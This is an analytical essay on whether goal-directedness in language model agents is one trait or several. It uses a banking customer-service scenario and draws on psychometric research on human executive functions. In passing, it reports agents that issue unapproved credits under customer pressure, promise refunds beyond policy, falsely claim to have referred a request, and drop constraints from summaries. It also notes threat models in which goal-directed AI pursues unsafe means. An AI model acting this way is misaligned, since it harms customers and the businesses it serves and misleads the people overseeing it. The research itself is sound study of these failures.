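# Is goal-directedness in language model agents one trait or several separable capacities?

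## What goal-directedness means and what would make it one thing

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to use its capabilities and resources to achieve a given goal. Psychologists have long studied it in people and animals, and AI researchers have recently begun to measure it in language model agents. These agents are language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that run in a loop with software tools, so the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

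An agent that pursues a goal over many steps draws on at least three capacities. Goal maintenance is keeping the goal and its constraints in force despite distraction and delay. Inhibition is withholding a strongly prompted or habitual response that conflicts with the goal. Plan switching is replacing a plan or rule that has stopped working while keeping the same goal. If the three capacities rise and fall together across agents, a single score for goal-directedness describes a real trait. If they vary separately, the score averages different capacities and may mislead anyone who relies on it.

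### One task at a bank

Suppose a customer calls her bank and a language model agent answers. Her wallet is gone, her account shows a payment she did not make, and she wants the card frozen and the money back. The case combines details from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for customer-service agents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains banking tasks in which the agent must find the bank's rules among some 700 internal documents. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks in six regulated fields, including banking.

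This bank wants customers to confirm in writing any error they report by phone. Under Regulation E, a US rule, it must tell the customer about this requirement during the call and give the address for sending the confirmation. The agent reads the rule early on, then goes through identity checks, database look-ups and several exchanges with a worried customer before acting on it. An agent with poor goal maintenance files the dispute correctly but never gives the notice. Yu and colleagues ran seven models through 120 tasks and found that 69% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 14% also followed the required process. Poor goal maintenance cannot explain that whole gap, because an agent that misread a rule at the start fails the same check as one that lost track of it later.

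Later, the customer tells the agent that the bank has approved her dispute and asks for the credit. When the agent last checked the system, the dispute was still under review. A confident request from the person the agent serves strongly prompts the wrong action, and an agent with poor inhibition issues the credit. Shi and colleagues saw many agents do this in a similar task, although misplaced trust in customers explained only about 4% of the failures they classified. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a more obvious case, in which a customer demands a refund far above the policy limit and the agent fails if it promises the money or falsely claims to have referred the request to the finance department. Good inhibition is harder to see, but a transcript from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example. The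 agent confirms a customer's identity, finds an internal risk flag that rules out a refund, and reasons that it should not disclose the flag.

The obvious plan for the card is to freeze it, as the customer asked, but the rules for this type of card and its recent transactions call for cancellation. The goal is still to secure the account, but the agent has to change its plan. An agent that cannot switch keeps trying to freeze the card. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports similar behaviour in one model, which made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three turns running in 12.4% of its samples. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analyses 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and in 13 of them the model repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. Agents also make the opposite error, giving up the goal along with the plan. *ComplexMCP*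 (2026) describes models, GPT-5 most of all, that abandoned a task after a temporary tool error.

Newer models still have this problem. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents controlling a simulated robot arm on 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap that makes the common-sense approach fail every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in half of cases and within three attempts in 87%.

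A mistake often has more than one possible explanation. The agent that credited the account may have lost track of the rule, or it may have still had the rule but given in, and the bank's records would look the same either way. Psychologists faced a similar problem with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Its scoring separates perseverative errors, where the person sticks with the old rule, from failures to maintain set, where the person loses a rule that still works. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) adapts the procedure to agents whose reliable tools change partway through a run. Most agent benchmarks include no comparable test.

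### What an agent is, and what it remembers

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it stateless. The software around the model, known as the harness, supplies its instructions, tools, history and notes. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) argues that a harness needs four parts. Without a loop, the model answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot look up or change an account. Without some management of the history, old tool outputs pile up and make the relevant information hard to find. Without control mechanisms, such as limits and checks that work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions, nobody can tell whether a dispute the agent reports as filed was actually filed.

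The context is the text that the harness gives the model at each step. *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as the agent's working state, which holds observations, constraints, partial progress and unfinished subgoals. This makes maintenance in agents unlike human memory, where a rule fades or other thoughts crowd it out. An agent's rule is a line of text that may still be in the context word for word at step 200, or may be gone entirely, depending on what the harness did in between.

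When the context grows too long, the harness usually compacts it: the model writes a summary, the harness discards the history, and work continues from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules through long programming tasks: no copying of the reference program, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the harness had asked the model to preserve constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

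In real coding sessions, summaries also omitted 37% of users' instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those about what to build. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which seldom includes prohibitions. The requirement to notify the bank's customer is the kind of instruction that gets omitted.

An agent can also keep the text of its goal and still stray from it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, told them to maximise profit, and used other messages to press them to favour low emissions. Nearly all the models tested held to the goal for 30 steps. But when the same models were given a history in which a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had already strayed, and took over from there, several kept straying. The reasoning versions of Claude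 Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally seemed to identify the right goal and still struggled to pursue it. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the set-up shows that an agent can begin work with another agent's memory of the last thirty decisions, which has no human counterpart.

A maintenance score therefore measures a model and its harness together. If two models run in different harnesses, the gap between their scores may come entirely from differences in the quality of the summaries.

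### What goal-directedness is not

The definition at the head of this section follows *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025). The experiments used a world of toy blocks whose heights the agent could measure only roughly, but as often as it liked. Models measured a block several times when their whole task was to estimate its height. Every model took fewer measurements when the estimate was a step towards building a tower, and most then built a worse tower than they could have. Everitt and colleagues scored this failure to fully use an ability by comparing what an agent achieves with what it would achieve if it used its abilities to the full.

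Such a score can be higher or lower than task success would suggest. GPT-4o stacked blocks almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers, so its goal-directedness was low for its ability. An agent that is bad at measuring but does its best can be fully goal-directed and still fail. An agent can also break the goal's constraints and still be counted as successful. *τ-bench* (2024), the benchmark that Shi and colleagues extended, acknowledges that an agent may reach the right final state after issuing a return that the customer never confirmed.

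General capability, the broad competence that raises a model's scores on most benchmarks, is harder to set aside. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent which keeps failing may lack the ability to succeed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, 2024) counts both the intention to fulfil a goal and competence at fulfilling it, and gives competence more weight on the grounds that an incompetent agent poses less danger. Including competence is sensible when estimating danger, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether three capacities form a single trait, because competence could raise all three scores without any other connection between them.

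A model can also be goal-directed without having goals of its own. Everitt and colleagues tested only how models pursue the goal given in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, and such a model might take too few measurements because it is faithfully pursuing that goal instead. A low score could reflect either this or a lack of effort.

Consistent preferences are another distinct property. An agent has them if its choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Economists describe such a ranking with a utility function, and some measures of goal-directedness are based on how well a utility function predicts what an agent does. But an agent can be goal-directed without a stable ranking. In another test, Menon and colleagues told agents to maximise profit for 15 steps and then rewrote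 the instructions to demand low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models changed course at once, as a goal-directed agent should when it is given a new goal, but no single ranking of profit against emissions fits their choices over the whole run. Goal-directedness in the sense used here is therefore not enough to make an agent coherent, meaning that its actions across time and situations serve one stable set of goals.

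### Three senses of unity

"One trait" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Goal-directedness could be one trait in three senses. The weakest is unity across models, which means that agents that score well on maintenance also tend to score well on inhibition and plan switching. Unity of mechanism means that the same process inside a single model serves all three capacities. Unity under change means that training or prompting that improves one capacity also improves the others.

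Scores on different capacities can correlate strongly even when the capacities share no mechanism. Suppose three separate mechanisms produce the three capacities in each of a set of models, and a model's score on each capacity is the sum of two parts. One part depends on how much the developer spent on training and is the same for all three capacities. The other is specific to that capacity and independent of everything else. If the spending part has a variance of 4 across the models and each specific part has a variance of 1, the correlation between any two capacities is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Someone who saw only the scores would infer a strong common trait. Yet an engineer could disable one mechanism in any of these models and leave the other two intact, and among models with equal training budgets the correlation would be zero.

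Real results can have a similar shape. In the robot tasks of Xie and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra beat the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on every kind of trap, by 89% to 33% where the gripper was misaligned, for instance, and by 92% to 25% where the obvious strategy was blocked. One ranking seems to sum this up. But when the researchers revealed the hidden cause of the trouble, most of the errors of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 disappeared, whereas weaker models also struggled to carry out the movements. The scores rose together although the models failed for different reasons. (These tasks all concern recovery from failure, so they illustrate the logic and do not settle how the three capacities relate.)

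Weak correlations between scores also don't prove that the capacities are separate. If every model in a sample does almost equally well, scores on different tests will barely correlate, even if the tests rely on the same mechanism.

Researchers have to examine a model's internals to establish unity of mechanism. Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, as it moved through grid mazes. From its internal activity they could decode its approximate position, the goal's location, and several steps of its plan. They also placed a useless key in some mazes, and 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward the key, which looks like a lapse of inhibition. They did not investigate whether the same internal process holds the goal and resists the key, as unity of mechanism would require. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests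 to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them.

Interventions can also help test whether the three capacities change together. Everitt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on one block task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer did not matter. A test of unity would use similar prompts and measure all three capacities before and after. Joint improvement would not by itself show that they are one trait, since training data that happened to exercise all three could strengthen three separate mechanisms at once.

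### Why the answer matters

Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems that use unsafe means in pursuit of a long-term goal, and many threat models (accounts of how AI could cause serious harm) assume an agent that is good at all three capacities. If the capacities form one trait, a high score on any one is a warning about the others, and developers who train agents to persist at customer service also strengthen the other capacities those threat models assume. If they are separate, an agent could hold a goal for days but be very poor at holding back, which poses a different danger and requires different tests. Psychologists have debated the same question about executive functions, the processes by which people control their own thought and action. Since 2000 they have studied it with factor analysis, a statistical method that infers unobserved common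 variables from the correlations among many test scores. They focused on updating the contents of working memory, inhibition, and shifting between tasks, which are close to the capacities proposed for agents. The method requires only scores from many subjects on several tests of each capacity, so in principle researchers can apply it to language models if they keep the harness the same across tests.

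## How psychologists test whether executive functions share a common factor

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations. When many people take several tests, those who do well on one usually do a little better than average on the others, and a psychologist may suspect that one ability lies behind all the scores. In the simplest version of that idea, the one-factor model, a person's score on test i is

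x_i = λ_i·g + ε_i

The common factor g is the person's level of the supposed ability, which nobody observes directly. The loading λ_i is how strongly the test is related to g. The term ε_i covers everything else that affects the score, such as skills that only this test needs or a bad night's sleep. We assume that x_i and g each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the ε terms are independent of g and of one another.

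The correlation between two tests is then the average product of their scores. Multiplying λ_i·g + ε_i by λ_j·g + ε_j gives four terms, and the three that contain an ε average out to zero. That leaves

r_ij = λ_i·λ_j

So if three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, their correlations are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. A researcher knows only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. To find the first test's loading, the researcher multiplies the two correlations that involve that test and divides by the third. The result is the square of the loading, 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The squared loading is also the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 64%.

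### Why three tests cannot settle the matter

Recovering the loadings from three tests provides little support for the one-factor model. Three tests yield only three correlations, and the model has three adjustable loadings, so it can match the correlations exactly, with none left over to test it.

Suppose test 1 draws on mental processes A and B, test 2 on A and C, and test 3 on B and C. Each test also has its own noise, and all these parts are independent and equally variable. Any two tests then share one of their three parts, so every correlation is 1/3. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with loadings of 0.58, even though no process is common to all three tests.

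The only other possible result is an estimate outside the valid range, called a Heywood case. For example, correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 give one test a squared loading of 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.8, which would mean that the factor accounts for 180% of that test's variance. A Heywood case can mean that the model is wrong, but it can also arise by chance in a small sample.

A study might give each language model agent one test each of goal maintenance, inhibition and plan switching. If scores on these three tests correlated positively, the study would usually produce a common factor, regardless of how the capacities were related.

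With four tests, the data can contradict the one-factor model. There are six correlations but only four loadings, and the model requires the products r_12·r_34, r_13·r_24 and r_14·r_23 to be equal. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.4, all three products are 0.096. If tests 3 and 4 also share another skill, such as fast reading, that raises their correlation from 0.20 to 0.50, the first product rises to 0.24 while the other two stay at 0.096. No set of four loadings can then reproduce all six correlations.

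### One factor, several factors, or both

In a correlated-factors model, each capacity has its own factor, and a test loads only on the factor for the capacity it measures. Two inhibition tests with loadings λ_i and λ_j correlate at λ_i·λ_j. An inhibition test and a shifting test correlate at λ_i·φ·λ_j, where φ is the correlation between the two factors. If every loading is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, tests of the same capacity correlate at 0.36 and tests of different capacities at 0.18. The capacities are more unified the higher φ is, from independent at 0 to equivalent to the one-factor model at 1.

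A nested model, which statisticians also call a bifactor model, divides the scores differently. Every test loads on a common factor, and some tests also load on a specific factor s that is independent of the common one:

x_i = λ_i·g + γ_i·s + ε_i

If each test loads 0.5 on the common factor and 0.4 on the factor specific to its capacity, two shifting tests correlate at 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and a shifting test and an inhibition test correlate at 0.25. This version of the model is convenient for testing whether intelligence, for example, correlates with what the capacities share or with what sets them apart. But as Friedman and Robbins (2021) point out in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, it seldom fits much better or worse than a model with correlated factors, so researchers can rarely choose between the two on fit alone.

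A program finds the loadings that bring the model's implied correlations as close as possible to the observed ones, and the researcher then assesses the remaining mismatch. The chi-square statistic (χ²) grows with this mismatch. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the tests are unrelated, and researchers usually want a value above 0.90 or 0.95. Adding parameters can never worsen the raw fit, so when one model is a restricted version of another, researchers test whether the restriction raises χ² by more than chance would explain.

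All of this requires a hypothesis about which tests belong together. A researcher without one can use parallel analysis to estimate the number of factors. The method uses the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance that one dimension captures, measured in units of one test's variance. Nine tests that all correlate at 0.2 have a first eigenvalue of 2.6 and eight more of 0.8. The researcher generates many sets of random scores for the same number of tests and subjects, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. With 137 subjects, the largest random eigenvalue averages about 1.4, well below 2.6. With 20 subjects, it averages more than 2, so the same common factor is hard to tell from noise.

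### Nine tasks and 137 students

By the late 1990s, many researchers had measured how people's scores on complicated tests, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, correlated with each other. The correlations rarely exceeded 0.40, so some concluded that executive functions had little in common. Patients who failed one such test but passed another seemed to support this view.

Psychologists can observe executive functions only through the other processes they control. A person can do badly on a test of inhibition because of weak inhibition, slow reading or poor eyesight. Psychologists call this problem task impurity, and it can hide a real relationship between functions. In *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015) observe that even the card-sorting test, which seems fairly specific, also requires learning from feedback.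 To address this problem, psychologists measure each function with several tasks that have little else in common and analyse only what those tasks share. Miyake and Friedman call the result a "purer" measure in their review, *Individual Differences in Executive Functions* (2012).

Miyake, Friedman and colleagues established this approach in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2000). They tested 137 undergraduates at the University of Colorado on three tasks for each of three functions, in two sessions of about an hour and a half.

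| Function | Task | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | Plus–minus | Adds 3 to the numbers on one list, subtracts 3 on another, and alternates on a third | Extra time for alternating |
| Shifting | Number–letter | Judges either the number or the letter in a pair such as 7G, depending on its place on the screen | Extra time when the judgement changes |
| Shifting | Local–global | Counts the lines in a large figure or in the small figures that form it, depending on the colour | Extra time when the colour changes |
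| Updating | Keep track | Watches 15 words go by and recalls the last one in each of four or five categories | Words recalled |
| Updating | Tone monitoring | Listens to high, medium and low tones and responds to every fourth tone of each pitch | Correct responses |
| Updating | Letter memory | Watches a list of unknown length and recalls the last four letters | Letters recalled |
| Inhibition | Antisaccade | Resists looking at a flash on one side, to catch an arrow that appears for 150 milliseconds on the other | Arrows identified |
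| Inhibition | Stop-signal | Sorts words quickly into animals and non-animals, but does nothing on hearing a tone | Failures to stop |
| Inhibition | Stroop | Names the colour of the print when the word spells a different colour | Extra time compared with naming the colour of asterisks |

The raw correlations were as low as in earlier work, from −0.05 to 0.34, but on average, tasks for the same function correlated more strongly than tasks for different functions. The average correlation was 0.29 among the shifting tasks, 0.25 among the updating tasks and 0.19 among the inhibition tasks. Between functions, the average was 0.16 for shifting and updating, 0.14 for updating and inhibition, and 0.09 for shifting and inhibition.

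These small correlations imply a fairly strong relationship between the functions. In the correlated-factors model, φ is roughly the average correlation between tasks from two different functions, divided by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each function. For shifting and updating, that is 0.156 / √(0.290 × 0.253), or about 0.57. The full analysis by Miyake and colleagues gave 0.56 for that pair, 0.63 for updating and inhibition, and 0.42 for shifting and inhibition.

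The three-factor model had a χ² of 20.29 and a CFI of 1.00. Forcing all three correlations between the factors to 1 raised χ² to 36.17, and forcing them to 0 raised it to 47.03. Both increases were far larger than chance would explain, so the functions were related but distinct. Miyake and colleagues called this pattern "unity and diversity", and researchers still use the phrase.

The evidence for separateness is weaker than the study's fame suggests. Treating updating and inhibition as the same factor raised χ² by 4.00, barely above the 3.84 threshold for significance. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.96, so the two could be loosely related or nearly identical. When the one-factor model was tested on its own, the χ² test didn't reject it either. Parallel analysis might well have kept only one factor, because a table built from the average correlations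 above has a second eigenvalue of 1.2, slightly less than random data would give. Parallel analysis is known to miss factors that correlate with one another, so this doesn't refute the three-factor model, but it shows how much the choice of three factors depended on the prior hypothesis.

The shifting scores were all times and the updating scores were all counts of correct answers, so the two factors might have looked separate only because one measured speed and the other accuracy. Miyake and colleagues replied that the inhibition tasks mixed the two kinds of score and still fitted the model. They also found that the three factors predicted different things outside the original nine tasks. Shifting predicted how often students stuck with an outdated rule in card sorting (coefficient 0.38). Inhibition predicted performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the right move often looks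 like a step backwards (0.37), and updating predicted memory for words learned between sums (0.61). None of the three predicted how well people did two tasks at once. If the factors had been the same ability, they should have predicted the same things, so these differences are better evidence of diversity than the narrow margins in the fit statistics.

### Inhibition without a factor of its own

Later work by Friedman, Miyake and others replaced the three correlated factors with a nested model that includes a common factor. Updating and shifting each kept a specific factor, but inhibition did not, because the inhibition tasks had nothing further in common once the common factor was accounted for. Karhadkar, Friedman and colleagues (2026) still use this model in *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions*, and report that work with it has found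 no variance specific to inhibition.

This means that whatever makes one person better than another at resisting the flash in the antisaccade task also helps with updating and shifting. People can still inhibit responses, and inhibition tasks still measure something. Friedman and Miyake interpret the common factor as goal maintenance. On their account, a person looks away from a flash by keeping the instruction "look away" active enough to override a reflex, and doesn't need a separate ability to inhibit. Every other task in the battery also requires keeping an instruction in mind, which would explain why they all share the factor.

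The statistics fit this reading, but they also fit another that Miyake and colleagues proposed alongside it in 2000. In that alternative, all three functions depend on some inhibitory process, because updating requires suppressing old information and shifting requires suppressing the old rule. If inhibition and the common factor coincide, the factor can be described equally well as maintenance or as inhibition. In the original sample, however, updating was closer to the common factor than inhibition was. Applying the three-test formula to the correlations of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.42 gives loadings on a higher common factor of 0.92 for updating, 0.69 for inhibition and 0.61 for shifting. The confidence intervals are so wide that this order could easily be due to chance.

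A simulation gives the goal-maintenance reading some independent support. *The contribution of latent factors of executive functioning to mind wandering* (Marcusson-Clavertz, Persson and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that Herd and colleagues built with one layer for the prefrontal cortex, which holds the current goal, and another for the basal ganglia, a group of deeper brain structures that let new goals in. Strengthening the goal signal in the prefrontal layer reduced interference on the Stroop task, as better maintenance should. It also slowed switching between tasks, because the old goal was harder to dislodge. Strengthening the signal that clears old goals made switching faster but did not change Stroop interference.

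So one mechanism can strengthen one capacity while weakening another. If a population differed mainly in the strength of the goal signal, maintenance and switching would correlate negatively even though both depended on the same process. There are hints of this in people. Some studies found that those with high shifting-specific scores had slightly lower intelligence and more attention problems, although a later study did not replicate the link with intelligence.

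The factors found in humans also match the three agent capacities imperfectly. Miyake and colleagues distinguish updating, the deliberate replacement of items in working memory, from simply holding them there. In the usual interpretation of the nested model, goal maintenance is what the three executive functions share, rather than one of the three.

### Do the models replicate?

A model that fits one sample may fit it partly by chance. Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, reviewed factor analyses of 46 samples with 9,756 people in total and found that published studies had chosen models with one to five factors. They then used 21 correlation tables from these studies to simulate 5,000 samples and fitted seven models. They counted a model as accepted if the program reached a solution and the fit met the usual thresholds.

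No model was accepted consistently. Among adults, the nested model did best but was accepted only 41–42% of the time. It did clearly better than the other models in 8–30% of cases, depending on how large a margin counted as clear. Among children and adolescents, the one-factor model did best, and was accepted 32–36% of the time. Karr and colleagues suspect that journals favour well-fitting models from samples too small to support them, which would make published results look cleaner than they are.

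Defenders of unity and diversity can point out that a low acceptance rate does not favor any rival account. With about a hundred people and weak loadings, even the true model will often fail to converge or miss a fit threshold. The broad pattern has also replicated more consistently than any exact model. Friedman and Robbins combined six studies with similar tasks and samples of 137 to 786 people, and cite many others in which the functions are correlated but distinct. In a meta-analysis of factor studies in young children, Bandettini, Giofrè and colleagues (2025) put the correlation between working memory and inhibition at 0.66 and judged the two still distinguishable. It seems reasonably well established that executive functions in adults are related but not identical, but not how many there are or whether a nested model describes them better than correlated factors.

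### Inhibition tasks that barely correlate

Of the executive functions, inhibition has the weakest evidence for being a single factor. *The common factor of executive functions* (Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 study in which Rey-Mermet and colleagues gave people 11 inhibition tasks and could not find a coherent pattern of correlations among them. At best, the tasks split into two related groups, one for resisting a habitual response and one for ignoring distractions. A follow-up that scored accuracy instead of speed found no clearer pattern.

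Paap and Sawi (2014), in *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning*, also list a correlation of −0.01 between two popular measures of interference, and six correlations among four variants of the Stroop task, none of them significant. Three studies did find correlations of 0.25 to 0.35 in absolute value between the antisaccade task and a test of ignoring distracting arrows. Still, Paap and Sawi find it "somewhat unsettling" that inhibition seems to unify executive function when no task can serve as a standard measure of it.

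One explanation is noise. A test's reliability, in the sense that matters here, is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

(A fuller version adds any overall change between sessions to the denominator.) Unreliable tests correlate weakly even when they measure closely related things. If R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of two tests, then

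r_observed = r_true × √(R_x·R_y)

Two tests with a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 will show a correlation of about 0.3. Statisticians call this attenuation.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) showed in *The reliability paradox* why the tasks with psychology's most dependable effects have low reliability. Experimenters value a task like the Stroop because nearly everyone shows the effect, and to a similar degree. But when people hardly differ, reliability falls, even when the experimenter measures carefully. With an error variance of 50, a task has a reliability of 0.5 if the variance between people is also 50, but only 0.17 if that variance is 10. Hedge and colleagues tested students twice on seven classic tasks, about three weeks apart. Reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82 and were low for most of the tasks, mainly because people differed little.

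Subtraction also makes scores less reliable. The Stroop score is the time for conflicting words minus the time for neutral items, which is meant to remove a person's general speed. Suppose the times in each condition have a variance of 100, with 90 from real differences between people and 10 from measurement error, so each has a reliability of 0.9. Fast people are fast in both conditions, so suppose the real parts have a covariance of 80. The difference then has a real variance of 90 + 90 − 2 × 80 = 20 and an error variance of 10 + 10 = 20, so its reliability is only 0.5. Löffler and colleagues cite a review of 406 measures that found an average reliability of 0.63 for the difference scores of inhibition tasks and 0.78 for those of shifting tasks.

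Measurement noise does not fully explain the low correlations between tasks in the 2000 data, however. Two of the updating tasks, keep track and letter memory, had reliabilities of only 0.31 and 0.42. Correcting their correlation of 0.34 for attenuation gives 0.94, so they may well measure the same ability. The Stroop and stop-signal tasks had higher reliabilities, 0.72 and 0.92, but their correlation was only 0.18, or 0.22 after correction. These reliabilities come from a single session, and a person's standing may shift over three weeks, so the true correlation could be somewhat higher. Even so, the two tasks seem to have little in common beyond what the uncorrected correlation shows.

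Factor analysis already allows for noise, since the error goes into ε and φ describes only what the tests share. But when the tests share very little, φ is estimated from small differences between small numbers. Researchers have tried using more trials, or measuring accuracy instead of speed. Haaf argues in *Rethinking the Reliability Paradox* that both remedies assume the problem is noise in individual performance. If people really differ little in inhibition, better measurement will mostly confirm that.

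### Is the common factor just speed?

People who think quickly do well on all kinds of timed tests, which could create a common factor unrelated to control. To test this, Löffler and colleagues used a drift–diffusion model, a mathematical model of simple decisions, instead of difference scores. In this model, evidence starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and builds up until it reaches one of them, when the person gives that answer. The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up. It is estimated from both response times and errors, so it avoids the mixture of speed and accuracy scores in earlier studies.

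One group of researchers estimated drift rates, which measure how quickly people take in information, for the demanding conditions of shifting, updating and inhibition tasks, and for three elementary tasks that require hardly any executive control. If the common factor contains something executive, some of it should remain after controlling for speed on the elementary tasks. They concluded that the common factor measures nothing but the speed of information uptake.

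Researchers who favour a distinct common factor have two replies. First, Karhadkar and colleagues describe earlier twin research in which the genetic correlations between perceptual speed and two executive factors ranged from 0.19 to 0.63, substantial but well short of 1. Second, they say that near-perfect overlap tends to appear in studies that do not adequately correct executive scores for baseline speed. Löffler and colleagues did control for speed, but they used separate tasks and deliberately avoided the subtraction that other researchers use.

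The other reply is that even elementary tasks require some goal maintenance. To press a button when a light comes on, a person has to remember the instruction and stay on task. If so, controlling for speed removes part of what the researchers are trying to measure. Statistics alone can't settle this dispute, because the answer depends on what one thinks the elementary tasks measure. For now, a common factor that disappears when researchers control for speed is weak evidence of a capacity for control, and those who believe in such a capacity need to find a measure of it that speed cannot explain.

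In 2019 Ian Eisenberg and colleagues gave the same people a large battery of tasks and questionnaires, all of which supposedly measured self-regulation. Scores on the tasks had little relation to scores on the questionnaires. The questionnaires modestly predicted life outcomes such as health and finances, and the tasks mostly did not. Attenuation may explain part of the gap. But the tasks measure how well people can control themselves for a few minutes under instruction, while the questionnaires ask how they usually behave. Goal-directedness is arguably closer to what the questionnaires measure, because it is a tendency to use one's abilities and not just an ability.

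### A common factor without a common cause

Even a reliable common factor that speed could not explain need not have a single cause. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed this in 2006 with a model they called mutualism, which they proposed as an explanation of general intelligence. In their model, abilities begin as separate and help one another grow. A good memory makes it easier to learn words, and a larger vocabulary gives memory more to hold on to. Each ability ends up at a level equal to its own natural limit plus some contribution from the others:

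x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij·x_j

Here K_i is the limit that ability i would reach alone, and M_ij is how strongly ability j boosts it. If three abilities have limits that are independent across people, and each gains 0.2 from every unit of each of the others, the three equations give a correlation of exactly 0.5 between every pair. A factor analyst would report a common factor with loadings of 0.71, even though the model contains no common factor.

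Mutualism and a common cause predict the same correlations between abilities but different effects of training. Under mutualism, improving one skill gradually improves the others, whereas if the abilities share a common cause, improving one skill by itself leaves the others unchanged. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two explanations only by intervening.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway put forward in 2016, resembles the example in which tests 1, 2 and 3 shared processes only in pairs. A mental test draws on many processes, some specific to words or shapes and some executive. The executive ones turn up in so many tests that almost any two tests share a few of them, which makes all the scores correlate even though no single process has to be common to every test. In this theory, executive processes also act as bottlenecks. Someone with an excellent vocabulary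 who loses track of the question will still get it wrong, because strength in one process doesn't make up for weakness in another.

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* applies the theory to executive functions by comparing simulated scores with a reanalysis of three real data sets. The comparison works only if each real task mainly measures its intended process, so it is vulnerable to the same task impurity that Miyake and colleagues faced.

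Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023), in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, question whether the three-factor model is adequate and prefer network models, which link tasks directly to one another without latent factors. Network models suit mutualism because they represent these direct links, but they don't prove it, since a network can also describe scores that come from a common cause.

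### Other populations

Correlations shrink when the members of a group are more alike. Suppose two tests each have half their variance from a common factor and correlate at 0.5. In a group with half the standard deviation on that factor, the correlation falls to 0.2. Miyake and colleagues warned that their students were a narrow group in this sense, and that executive functions might look less separate in a more varied group. The one-factor results among children suggest that age matters too.

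These statistical models do not assume that the subjects are people, so a study of agents could use them if it had several different kinds of test for each capacity, knew how reliable the tests were, and measured enough agents that differed for independent reasons. But the correlation of 0.63 between updating and inhibition comes from 137 students in Colorado, who had the same basic brain structure and broadly similar upbringings. Language models have neither, so their correlations have to be measured separately.

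## The view that goal-directedness is a single trait

The case for a single trait is that an agent can recognise a distraction only by comparing it with its goal, and a failed plan only by comparing the result with the plan's purpose. If the agent at the bank still has the goal of securing the customer's account when the system refuses to freeze the card, it can see that the account remains exposed and look for another way to protect it. If it retains only the instruction to freeze the card, it has nothing to check the refusal against and may simply try again. The goal and its constraints also give it a reason not to grant the early credit. On this view, inhibition and plan switching are goal maintenance applied to different problems, much as Friedman and Miyake interpret the common factor in people.

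Another argument for a single trait comes from training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. A long task often has a single score at the end. An agent fails if it loses the goal, follows a misleading prompt or sticks with a plan that can no longer work, so the reward favours the capacity to avoid each of these failures, even if the developer never thought of them separately.

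Such a reward would also tend to even out the three capacities, because improving the weakest one raises the success rate most. Suppose an agent finishes a task only if all three hold up, with independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, so that it succeeds 40.5% of the time. Raising the lowest probability by 0.1 adds 8.1 percentage points, while raising either of the others by 0.1 adds only 4.5.

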